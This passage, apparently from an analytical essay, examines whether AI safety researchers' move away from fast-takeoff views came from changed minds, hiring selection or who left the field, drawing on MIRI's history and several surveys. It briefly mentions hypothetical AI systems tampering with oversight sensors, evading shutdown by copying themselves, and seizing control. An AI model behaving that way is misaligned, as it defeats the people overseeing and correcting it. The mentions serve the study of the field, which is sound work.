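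A company could select for gradualists without asking applicants about takeoff. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew. Safety researchers in the San Francisco area often have close friends and partners at the AI companies. If managers there also favoured people they knew, a team's first few members could have had a lasting effect on its opinions. But many of the field's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings led them to join it, so hiring from the same social circle could also have brought in people who knew the older arguments well.

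Applicants also select employers. People who expect years of gradual progress can see the point of studying each new model and fixing its faults before the next one, while those who expect a sudden jump may doubt that such fixes will survive it and may not want to work for a company that could cause it. I suspect this matters more than anything the companies asked at interview. But it would explain a change in the whole field's views only if the people who were put off stayed out of AI safety altogether, rather than joining MIRI or working independently, which would only change where they worked.

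Once hired, researchers had reasons to move towards gradualism. They saw each model improve on the last and worked with colleagues who planned around such improvements. They may also have found it more comfortable to think their employer's progress would be gradual. In a repeated poll, all of these influences would look like conversion.

Hilton remembered OpenAI leaving room for research that had no commercial use. From about 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI became stricter about what staff could publish, so publications will be a worse guide to these researchers' beliefs after 2022 than before. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

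### Whether machine learning skill goes with gradualism

The composition account holds only if machine learning researchers were already more gradualist than the field's early members before they joined. One reason to expect this is that people who train models for a living see a long series of small improvements and know how often an impressive result depends on earlier work.

But the same experience can also support the opposite conclusion. As models grow, measures of their overall performance tend to improve smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. By late 2022, the required reading for Ngo's course included an essay in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that larger models tend to develop new behaviour that is hard to predict. A reader with a technical background could take this as a reason to expect surprises on the way to AGI.

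Surveying machine learning researchers more broadly wouldn't settle the matter either. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". The few who joined the alignment field before 2022 were unusual, and their views on takeoff may have been too.

How strongly an organisation can select among applicants also depends on what share it rejects. Suppose that 40% of applicants expect a fast takeoff, but only 25% of those who get an offer do. The organisers of the 2022 course, who made offers to 342 of 450 applicants, would have had to reject more than half of the applicants who expected a fast takeoff and only one in twenty of the others, and somebody would have noticed. A company that hires 2% of applicants would get the same result by accepting 1.25% of the first group and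 2.5% of the second, and its managers might never realise they were doing it.

On that reasoning, the large introductory course probably did little to select for views on takeoff, beyond whatever made people apply. Company hiring could select for those views much more strongly. The course could still influence participants over several weeks, and it assigned material arguing for rapid acceleration.

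To separate selection from influence, an organiser could ask all applicants for their views on takeoff, then ask participants again at the end of the course. Comparing the answers of accepted applicants with those of all applicants would measure selection. Any change in participants' answers during the course could then be attributed to influence, although some of it might have happened anyway as new AI systems came out. Asking rejected applicants a second time would help to measure how much. BlueDot Impact did something similar for careers, comparing what people planned in 2022 with what they were doing in 2024. Adding a question about takeoff to the application form would have provided the missing data for more than 400 people.

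### Ahmed's study of the community

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University examine recruitment as outsiders, looking at web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes their work as an ethnography. It concludes from their work that close networks and a common jargon give the community influence but may also lead its members to think alike.

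Ahmed said in an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many people who join AI safety had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They started with blogs and then read much the same books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. Ahmed also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about people who said they didn't agree with everything but liked the community, and about professors who took a grant without looking into the beliefs behind it.

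This is useful evidence that people join for companionship and money as well as because of the arguments, and that some of them don't share the views of those who recruited them. It doesn't show how many people fit each description. The team began in 2022, prompted by Sam Bankman-Fried's new philanthropy, and first looked at what the FTX Future Fund supported. That is a natural way to find people connected to effective altruism, but it would tend to miss researchers with other employers or funders. What people write in forums and papers can also differ from what they believe.

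The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors told Hendrix that its authors reviewed one another's work because the editors wanted a supportive process for critical papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere. Reviewers who shared the authors' scepticism may have been less likely to ask for evidence of disagreement within the community. A second study by the same group, which Princeton CITP announced alongside the first, examined how alignment researchers work and could in principle have found such disagreement.

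Ahmed's account of a common reading list does not explain why the field moved away from the older view of takeoff. If newcomers had simply absorbed *Superintelligence*, they should have helped sustain that view. They may have accepted the book's warning but doubted its account of how the danger would arrive, or they may have believed all of it until colleagues persuaded them that part of it was wrong. A study that began in 2022 started too late to observe either process as it happened.

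## Who stayed and who left

The field's average view would also have shifted if researchers who expected a sudden takeoff quit more often than their colleagues. There is no record of who left, so most of the evidence comes from MIRI's public statements and a few personal accounts. There is also a much-discussed theory about which researchers give up.

### Wentworth's model

The theory comes from John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research, assumes that most safety researchers avoid the problems that matter, and asks how this came about. He calls this avoidance streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

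He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and enter the field through MATS, AI Safety Camp or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. He has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders can see Bob's results far more easily than they can tell whether his work makes human extinction less likely, so they keep paying him.

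A moderate difference in how often people quit would have a large effect within a few years. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of those remaining in the first group quit, compared with a tenth in the second. After three years, about 12 people are still working on hard problems and 73 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 15%, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

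Alice doesn't leave AI safety, though. She would move from technical to non-technical researcher in McAleese's count, and a poll of both groups would still include her. The model is also about hard problems, not takeoff, so it would help explain the shift in views only if people who expected a sudden takeoff chose hard problems more often. That is plausible, since they have less reason to study methods that might work only on today's systems, but Wentworth gives no figures. His example also fits the end of the period best, because MATS was new then.

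Wentworth applies the same idea to AI companies. In his example, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy, either for show or out of honest concern. He meets two clever safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. If Eliezer is right, alignment is very difficult and nobody should be racing. Paul's view, read generously, might sometimes allow racing. Sam adopts Paul's view as the company's official one, and the staff hear a version even friendlier to racing than what Paul believes.

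The names clearly refer to Sam Altman, Yudkowsky and Christiano, but the story is hypothetical. Wentworth offers no evidence that any company chose its safety views this way. If one did, the choice would have affected the field's opinions mainly through staff who joined later and learned the company's official view.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems. Carol, another invented researcher, starts working on eliciting latent knowledge and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. That would hide its failures and remove the feedback people need to correct them. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and flinches away to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify the switch by saying that partial progress is useful,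 or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether the switch was justified, because her friends treat her work as valuable.

This "flinching away" model is hard to test. Wentworth expects that anyone who loses one justification will promptly find another, so a good reason and a rationalisation would look much the same to him. But one commenter remembered researchers saying openly, in about 2019, that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. Another commenter disagreed, saying that researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties and that about nine in ten of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked useful for the main problem.

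### Objections to the model

Choosing a tractable problem can be the right decision. If solving Alice's problem would be worth ten times as much as solving Bob's, but she has a 1% chance of success and he has a 20% chance, his project is worth twice as much in expectation. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. But a later reviewer of his essay *The Field of AI Alignment* thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was correct prioritisation of this kind, and that most of the essay was a complaint about other researchers' taste. A second reviewer found the "flinching away" model insightful, but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

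The first reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about several facts that anyone could check, including the technical background of MATS scholars. This matters because Wentworth blames recruitment. He thinks university effective altruism groups bring in fairly ordinary science students, who lack the mathematical tools to get started on the hard problems, and that the field should look for people at the level of a physics postdoc. If the trainees are better qualified than he thinks, lack of skill explains less of what they choose to work on.

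Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI generally. Many academics disliked OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on scaling up such models when it came out.

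Other critics doubted that Alice was right to stop. One thought that the known objections to work on eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out a messy, imperfect solution. This critic also thought that people often abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle. If so, the field would be losing impatient people rather than those who saw its problems most clearly.

### MIRI from 2017 to 2022

MIRI's history is the closest real case to Alice's. In 2017, it began exploring new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations, as it announced in its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. It wanted a practical basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train today's neural networks. MIRI's *2018 update* appealed for software engineers to join the work and explained a new policy of keeping research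 private by default.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes executive director Nate Soares as writing that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but they thought they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left for other work, while others tried to rescue the project or turned to different experiments. A year later, an outside review of the field reported that most of MIRI's engineers had left.

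The people running the project stopped it themselves. Funders had not lost patience, unlike those in Wentworth's story. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020 and had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. By the end of 2021 it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for around five years.

MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone, and expected their next projects to be unlike those popular elsewhere. Agent foundations research continued, with two new mathematical frameworks published in 2020. Staff views varied, however. That year, staff member Evan Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for prosaic alignment, which means making AI safe while building it with methods like today's machine learning.

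In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, describes 2021 and 2022 as years of looking for a better plan and talking to others in the field. MIRI also helped to set up a shared office for groups such as Redwood Research, and it often suggested that researchers and engineers who weren't a good fit for MIRI apply to Redwood. So the best-known organisation that held the sudden-takeoff view was helping to staff one that experimented on current models.

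On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He thought humanity would almost certainly not survive AI, but urged people to improve its chances anyway. He proposed measuring their contributions in bits of log odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only about 0.6. By this measure, people who think the situation is nearly hopeless can still achieve a great deal, which is a reason to stay.

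The date and the title confused many readers. A colleague at MIRI explained that the title was a joke but the pessimism was real, and that MIRI had not given up. MIRI also did not require its researchers to agree with Yudkowsky. Only five of them had answered a survey the colleague ran a year earlier, and they put the chance of a very bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

The post could have brought people in or driven them away. One reader said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while others expected it to demoralise people. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) accepts the bleak outlook for the sake of argument, but calls the framing depressing and unlikely to help its writer do good work.

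### Burnout and leaving

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had burned himself out to some degree in the years when the odds of survival had looked closer to even, and that he was now taking some time partly off. A headcount would include him among those who stayed, even though he was working less.

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes a more severe case. Taylor chose MIRI over Google and worked there from 2015 to 2017. During that time its leaders came to expect AGI much sooner, and the research became so secret that managers told staff not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor doubted that AGI was near. Colleagues tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, saying that discussing timelines could make it arrive sooner. She had a serious mental health crisis in October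 2017.

The cause of the crisis is disputed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blamed the influence of one of Taylor's collaborators, and Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards*. Another former MIRI researcher, who was there from March 2015 to June 2017, confirmed that the leaders had tried to convince staff that AGI was close, but thought the leaders sincerely believed it and meant no harm. The researcher also wrote that people around MIRI and CFAR had burned out and left quickly and often, especially at CFAR.

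Readers of these accounts noted that there was nothing to compare them with. One reader cited a pooled analysis of doctoral students in which 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Without a similar survey of AI safety researchers, it is impossible to say whether burnout was unusually common among them, let alone whether it was more common among those who expected a fast takeoff.

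Other people left for more ordinary reasons. Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima in southern Japan. Christiano paid for nine months, but Möhn's results weren't good enough to get more money from him, and two funds rejected his grant applications. Möhn also knew too little machine learning and mathematics, and lived too far from other researchers to get to know many of them. He couldn't move for family reasons. The full title adds "you better stay", and nothing in the article suggests despair about AI.

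Möhn left the field even though his projects followed up Christiano's ideas, which were popular. His case doesn't fit the idea that the field kept everyone who worked on popular, tractable problems, but it does support Wentworth's view that feedback is important. Möhn looked forward to developing software again because a developer can tell whether a program works, whereas he had always doubted whether his research was useful.

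Nobody seems to have published a retention rate for the field in these years. Surveys of former trainees come closest, but they don't cover MIRI's staff. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) lists 11 research staff at MIRI. McAleese's rough estimate for 2015 was about ten. MIRI hired researchers and engineers in between, so if that estimate is right, it must have lost nearly as many people as it gained.

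### Whether the pessimists left

Most of the prominent pessimists whose moves are on record did not leave the field. This suggests that pessimists did not leave in large numbers, since the known leavers would then probably include some of the most prominent.

| Who | What happened | Views on record |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | Left MIRI in 2017, later published work on AI forecasting | Thought AGI was further off than MIRI's leaders did |
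| Taylor's former colleague | Left MIRI in 2017 | Would not be surprised if AGI came soon, or if it didn't |
| Richard Möhn | Left alignment research in 2020, but coordinated applications for AI Safety Camp that winter | Gave none on takeoff |
| Most of MIRI's engineers | Left MIRI by the end of 2021, and it is unclear how many left the field | No individual views published |
| Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders | Changed employer | Not a reason they gave for leaving MIRI's side of the debate, since they had worked at OpenAI |
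| Paul Christiano | Changed employer, from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center | Expected a gradual takeoff |
| Nate Soares | Stayed at MIRI, where much of the research was private | Very pessimistic, expected a sudden jump |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Stayed at MIRI, working less by 2022 | Very pessimistic, expected a sudden jump |

The two researchers who left MIRI in 2017 were less convinced than its leaders that AGI was near, so they are not examples of the most alarmed people leaving. Christiano and Anthropic's founders all left OpenAI in late 2020 or soon after, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and kept working on AI safety elsewhere.

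The best-known pessimists stayed and kept arguing. In *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed several other researchers' plans and explained why he thought most would fail. His main objection was that they ignored what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, and it was still raising money two years later, as *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* shows.

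Famous pessimists are a poor sample of all pessimists, though. Yudkowsky had a secure position and a large readership, while a little-known engineer who lost hope could have taken another job without telling anyone why. The biggest gap in the record concerns MIRI's former engineers. If most of them shared their leaders' views and left AI safety altogether, the claim that pessimists left would be partly true.

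Even then, losing pessimists would reduce belief in fast takeoff only to the extent that pessimists were more likely than others to hold it. Suppose that half of a field are pessimists, and that 60% of the pessimists and 20% of the others expect a fast takeoff. If half of the pessimists leave, their share of the field falls from 50% to 33%, but the share of the field that expects a fast takeoff falls only from 40% to 33%.

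"Pessimist" can also mean several things. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) harshly criticizes the state of alignment research, but its author considers the problem solvable and rejects Yudkowsky's outlook. Someone with those views might leave a research group out of frustration without expecting a catastrophe or a sudden takeoff.

### Losing numbers and losing advocates

A few departures from the small field of 2015 could not have changed the 2022 average by much. In the invented example used earlier to explain the accounting, 65 of the 300 people in the final field, or 21.7%, expected a fast takeoff. If the five leavers had stayed and kept their belief, the figure would have been 70 out of 305, or 23.0%. In the version where 20 of the original 30 left, keeping them all would have raised it to 85 out of 320, or 26.6%. Losing two-thirds of the early field therefore lowers the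 final figure by about five points. The exit effect in that version was much larger because it measures how the departures changed the average of the original 30, before newcomers diluted that change.

Departures among the newcomers could have mattered far more. The 275 who were there at the end of the example, 20% of whom expected a fast takeoff, might be what remained of 550 who had joined. Suppose 220 of those 550 expected a fast takeoff and three-quarters of them left, while only a third of the other 330 did. That would leave 55 who expected a fast takeoff and 220 who didn't, as in the example. Selective quitting would have halved the share of newcomers expecting a fast takeoff from 40% to 20%, but someone comparing polls from 2015 and 2022 would attribute the result to entry, because the polls would miss everyone who joined and left in between. Many of MIRI's engineers probably joined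 and left in that period.

A view can lose most of its advocates with little change in how many people hold it, because a few people can do most of the arguing. If five of the 65 people who expected a fast takeoff wrote nearly all the essays defending it, their departure would lower the share of believers only from 21.7% to 20.3%. If they stayed but stopped publishing, the share wouldn't change. Either way, newcomers would find few recent arguments for a fast takeoff.

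Anyone who judged the field by its writing in 2019 or 2020 could have thought that belief in sudden takeoff had declined more than it had. MIRI adopted its policy of private research in 2018, the same year the gradualist essays appeared, and its researchers replied to those essays only briefly. In 2020 MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Yudkowsky's long exchange with Christiano about takeoff wasn't published until late 2021. However, the policy was about research, so it doesn't fully explain why MIRI's staff wrote so little in defence of an opinion they had already made public.

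MIRI's leaders may also have discouraged people who agreed with them. A theorist whom MIRI had supported wrote, in response to Wentworth, that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The theorist thought MIRI's extreme pessimism also reduced people's motivation, because it encouraged them to reason that if MIRI was right they were doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

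## What surveys show about changed minds

Staff lists and grant records show who worked in AI safety, but not what those people believed. Several researchers have asked them about their beliefs since 2020, but only one team asked whether they had changed their minds about the older picture of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

### The August 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The recipients included people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, but none at OpenAI or DeepMind. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

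Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The "Superintelligence" scenario involved "a single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity", which "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination" and then "causes the future to contain very little of what we value".

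Two of the other scenarios came from Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. In one, developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, which later fail catastrophically. In the other, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios".

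By then the older scenario, "Superintelligence", was one worry among several. All five scenarios had median probabilities between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, although at least one person still gave it 70% or more.

Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. If all 75 answered the question, that is 52 people.

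The closest any published figure comes to measuring conversion is that 52 of 75 respondents reported lower estimates than they had once held. Each respondent compared their own past and present views, so the change can't have come from newcomers with different opinions arriving or from anyone leaving. Random wavering is also an unlikely explanation. If people's estimates had merely drifted up and down, no more than about half should have ended lower, and 52 out of 75 would be roughly a one-in-a-thousand result.

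### Why people might report a lower estimate

Few people write down a probability in their first year in a new field, so most respondents were probably relying on memory. Some may exaggerate how firmly they once believed Bostrom's story because they are pleased with how much they have learned, while others may forget a real change because they assume they always thought what they think now. The median respondent rated their confidence in their present estimates at 2, on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), and respondents' recollections of earlier estimates are unlikely to be more reliable.

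Selection in who joins can also produce a real fall in estimates. If people's estimates fluctuate, many will join when theirs are near a high point, and their later estimates will tend to be lower even if they hear no new argument. This could explain some of the reported change among people who joined because of the "Superintelligence" scenario.

The number of known scenarios had also grown. Clarke and colleagues note that people had begun discussing almost all the alternatives only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who joined in 2014 might have put nearly all the probability on the one scenario they knew. Dividing the probability equally among the questionnaire's six options would cut that scenario's share to 17%, even if the researcher had found no fault with it.

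Clarke and colleagues similarly warn that respondents may have come to think other catastrophes would happen first, without finding fast takeoff any less plausible. For example, a researcher might once have given AI a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with the "Superintelligence" scenario accounting for four of those five percentage points, and now give AI a 20% chance, with the scenario still accounting for four points. The scenario's share of the risk would have fallen from 80% to 20%, even though the researcher thinks it as likely as before. If respondents compared shares, as the rest of the questionnaire encouraged them to, some of the 52 may have changed their minds only about war or misuse.

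The scenario also combines a fast rise in ability with the dominance of a single system, so a researcher who doubts either part has good reason to give it a lower probability. One researcher might still expect takeoff to last a month, but with several AIs advancing together. Another might expect a single system to take control after ten years of gradual progress. Only the second has a gradualist view of speed. Clarke and colleagues thought in hindsight that naming the scenario after Bostrom's book was probably a mistake, since the book describes many other scenarios.

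The results don't include people who had left the field by August 2020 or the 60 who received the questionnaire and didn't answer. The figure for everyone invited would be 39% if none of those 60 had lowered their estimates, and 83% if all of them had.

### Two histories behind the same answer

Even if the 52 people remembered correctly, their answers don't show how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from turnover, because Clarke and colleagues did not publish when respondents joined or how much their estimates changed. Two invented histories of the 75 people illustrate the problem. In both, 15 were already in the field in 2015, nobody left, and the average probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario fell from 40% in 2015 to 16% in 2020. (The real average in 2020 was between 15% and 18%.) All 15 veterans lowered their estimates, by 24 points on average. The histories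 differ only in what the 60 newcomers thought when they arrived.

| | Newcomers arrived with the older view | Most newcomers arrived without it |
|---|---|---|
| 37 newcomers who lowered their estimates | From 55% to 16% | From 21% to 16% |
| 23 newcomers who did not | 16% throughout | 16% throughout |
| Newcomers' average on arrival | 40% | 19% |
| Respondents reporting a lower estimate | 69% | 69% |
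| Part of the 24-point fall due to changed minds | 24 points | 7 points |
| Part due to who joined | None | 17 points |

Persuasion explains the whole fall in one history and less than a third of it in the other, but the questionnaire would have produced the same results in both. Asking people to give their first-year estimate as a number, and to say which year that was, would have distinguished the two histories.

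The 69% figure doesn't establish that any veteran changed their mind. Of the 75 respondents, 23 did not report a lower estimate. If 23 or fewer respondents had been in the field since 2015, all of them could be in that group, and all the revisions could have come from people who joined later. That would be surprising, since veterans had more time to reconsider and had joined when the older scenario was standard, but nothing published rules it out.

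The survey is strong evidence against the idea that hardly anybody in the field changed their mind. Even if turnover explains most of the shift, 52 people still moved in the same direction. For turnover to explain all of it, most of those 52 would have to have misremembered, or to have revised only their views of the other dangers.

### Differences between employers

If groups within the field disagree strongly, a change in their relative size can move the field's average view a long way. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, collected the best figures on this in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

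The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%. Those who named another organisation averaged 28%, and those who named OpenAI averaged 21%. The groups were small, and nobody named DeepMind, but the gap between MIRI and the rest is very large.

McAleese's headcounts put MIRI at about ten of the field's 22 technical researchers in 2015 and ten of 277 in 2022. If MIRI's staff had averaged 80% in both years and everyone else 28%, the field's average would have fallen from 52% to 30% without anyone changing their mind. The fall would have been smaller if MIRI's researchers were less pessimistic in 2015, which they may well have been. The question was also about the danger, not the speed of takeoff. Still, this is the strongest numerical support for the composition account, because it uses real differences of opinion between groups.

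The same gap affects any comparison between surveys. Clarke and colleagues also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The full results are unpublished, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a median of about 10% and a range of 0.1% to 100%. Bensinger's median was 30%, although his question covered fewer kinds of catastrophe and should, if anything, have produced lower answers.

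One of the researchers behind the 2020 survey suggested that the gap was partly due to MIRI's share of the respondents. MIRI employed five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and one of 43 in the 2020 survey. With the averages above, that difference alone would produce a mean of 37% in Bensinger's survey and 29% in the other. The actual means were 40% and 23%, so the difference in MIRI's share might explain about half of the gap.

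Bensinger named the answer options as another cause. The 2020 questionnaire listed 14 probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal. Respondents to his own survey knew that a MIRI employee was asking, and some had followed an online discussion in which he argued that the risk was high.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value because the field had failed to solve some technical safety problem. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave more than 10% on the closest question in his survey. He expected that this partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017, but thought it also cast doubt on his original claim. Nobody had polled the researchers in 2017, so the baseline is his guess, which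 may have been wrong from the start.

Respondents' type of work made less difference to their answers than whether they worked at MIRI. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical people were more worried about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing, with differences of about 10% versus 15%. If the two groups also differed by five percentage points on the "Superintelligence" scenario, raising the share of policy researchers from a fifth of the field to half would lower the field's average for that scenario by only 1.5 points.

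Neither survey included DeepMind's researchers. In 2022, however, Yudkowsky published a list of 43 arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in ruin, and eight members of the company's alignment team rated each one. Their answers appear in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The team members largely agreed that human ability is not a natural limit for AI, and that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over.

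They were much more divided over Yudkowsky's claim that fast gains in capability are likely and could break many safety measures at once. One agreed, expecting both AI development and the world to become "very crazy very fast" after roughly human-level AI. Another mostly agreed but added that "fast need not imply discontinuous", and a third doubted that fast gains were likely. The team said its disagreements depended partly on whether capabilities will increase smoothly.

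So in at least one company team, people could reject a sudden jump and keep much of the rest of the older view, including its expectation of a fast takeoff. That makes employment at an AI company a poor proxy for belief in a gradual takeoff. Counting the team's votes would also be risky, because members often accepted an argument but disagreed about how much danger it implied. The published tables sort each row of answers from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't track one person's answers across questions. The eight respondents also did not report what they had believed when they entered the field.

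### Forecasters rewarded for persuading each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict the future, has watched experts argue about AI in more controlled conditions. Its first large attempt was a tournament that ran from June through October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. According to Karger (2023), *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the organisers gave the 169 participants incentives to explain their forecasts, persuade one another and update their forecasts.

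Karger reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the forecasting tournament, with the largest disagreement about AI. The superforecasters hardly changed their estimates of extinction risk in response to the experts' much higher ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so neither side had an obvious reason to change its mind. The organisers also found that the participants most worried about AI expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. If safety researchers make the same mistake about their colleagues, impressions from conversation, like those in the 2019 forum discussion, will be a poor guide to what the field believes.

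The 2023 debate between worried participants and sceptics was a follow-up to find out why the two sides still disagreed, and it also brought them little closer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked which questions about events before 2030 would, once answered, bring the groups together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

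Some of the disagreement resembled the argument over takeoff. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity was unlikely to die out quickly. The worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups kept their starting points after eight weeks of reading and video calls. But the sceptics would have changed their views if they had seen AI systems demonstrate dangerous abilities.

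Both studies tested persuasion under difficult conditions, partly because the superforecasters were mostly outsiders with little reason to adopt the field's opinions. Most people in the 2020 survey had years to reconsider, during which they saw new AI systems and worked alongside others who were also reconsidering. The studies therefore don't contradict the 69%, but they make it less likely that a few weeks of reading the gradualist essays converted many committed opponents.

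Colleagues may have mattered more. For both groups in the 2023 debate, whether their peers changed their minds by 2030 was highly informative about whether they would change their own. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than because they wanted to fit in. If AI safety researchers behave the same way, newcomers with gradualist views could have helped convert the veterans, and turnover would have caused some of the persuasion.

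### Who gets asked

More recent surveys show how easily the choice of respondents can create the appearance of a consensus. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, and nobody with similar views took part. Many participants criticised MIRI, which had no chance to reply.

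Four of the 17 thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning that AI able to do AI research would lead to superintelligence within months, days or hours. Only one thought it unlikely, though a group without MIRI might be expected to favour gradual takeoff. The other 12 have no recorded opinion, so the share of the group that considered a hard takeoff likely could be anywhere from 24% to 94%.

The label also covered quite different expectations. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking fairly normal to having out-of-control superhuman AI in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, who also thought AI's ability to do AI research would be a critical threshold, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. The picture of the field therefore depends on whether views like Cotra's are classed as fast or gradual takeoff.

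The latest survey of the field's leaders dates from February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. The published results cover 59 attendees, whom the organisers described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median forecast was AGI by 2033.

One critic replied that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle, which the critic guessed made up perhaps 30% of thinking on these subjects. Another critic named five groups outside that circle, including MIRI's, academic machine learning researchers and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the five groups were decently represented.

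The same critic objected that attendees had received a reading list promoting some of the priorities they then endorsed. An organiser answered that many had probably filled in the survey before reading the list. A third commenter noted that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

The medians from the three surveys of the field, taken in order, might suggest that its members became much more worried after 2020 and then slightly less so.

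| Survey | Replies | What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% |
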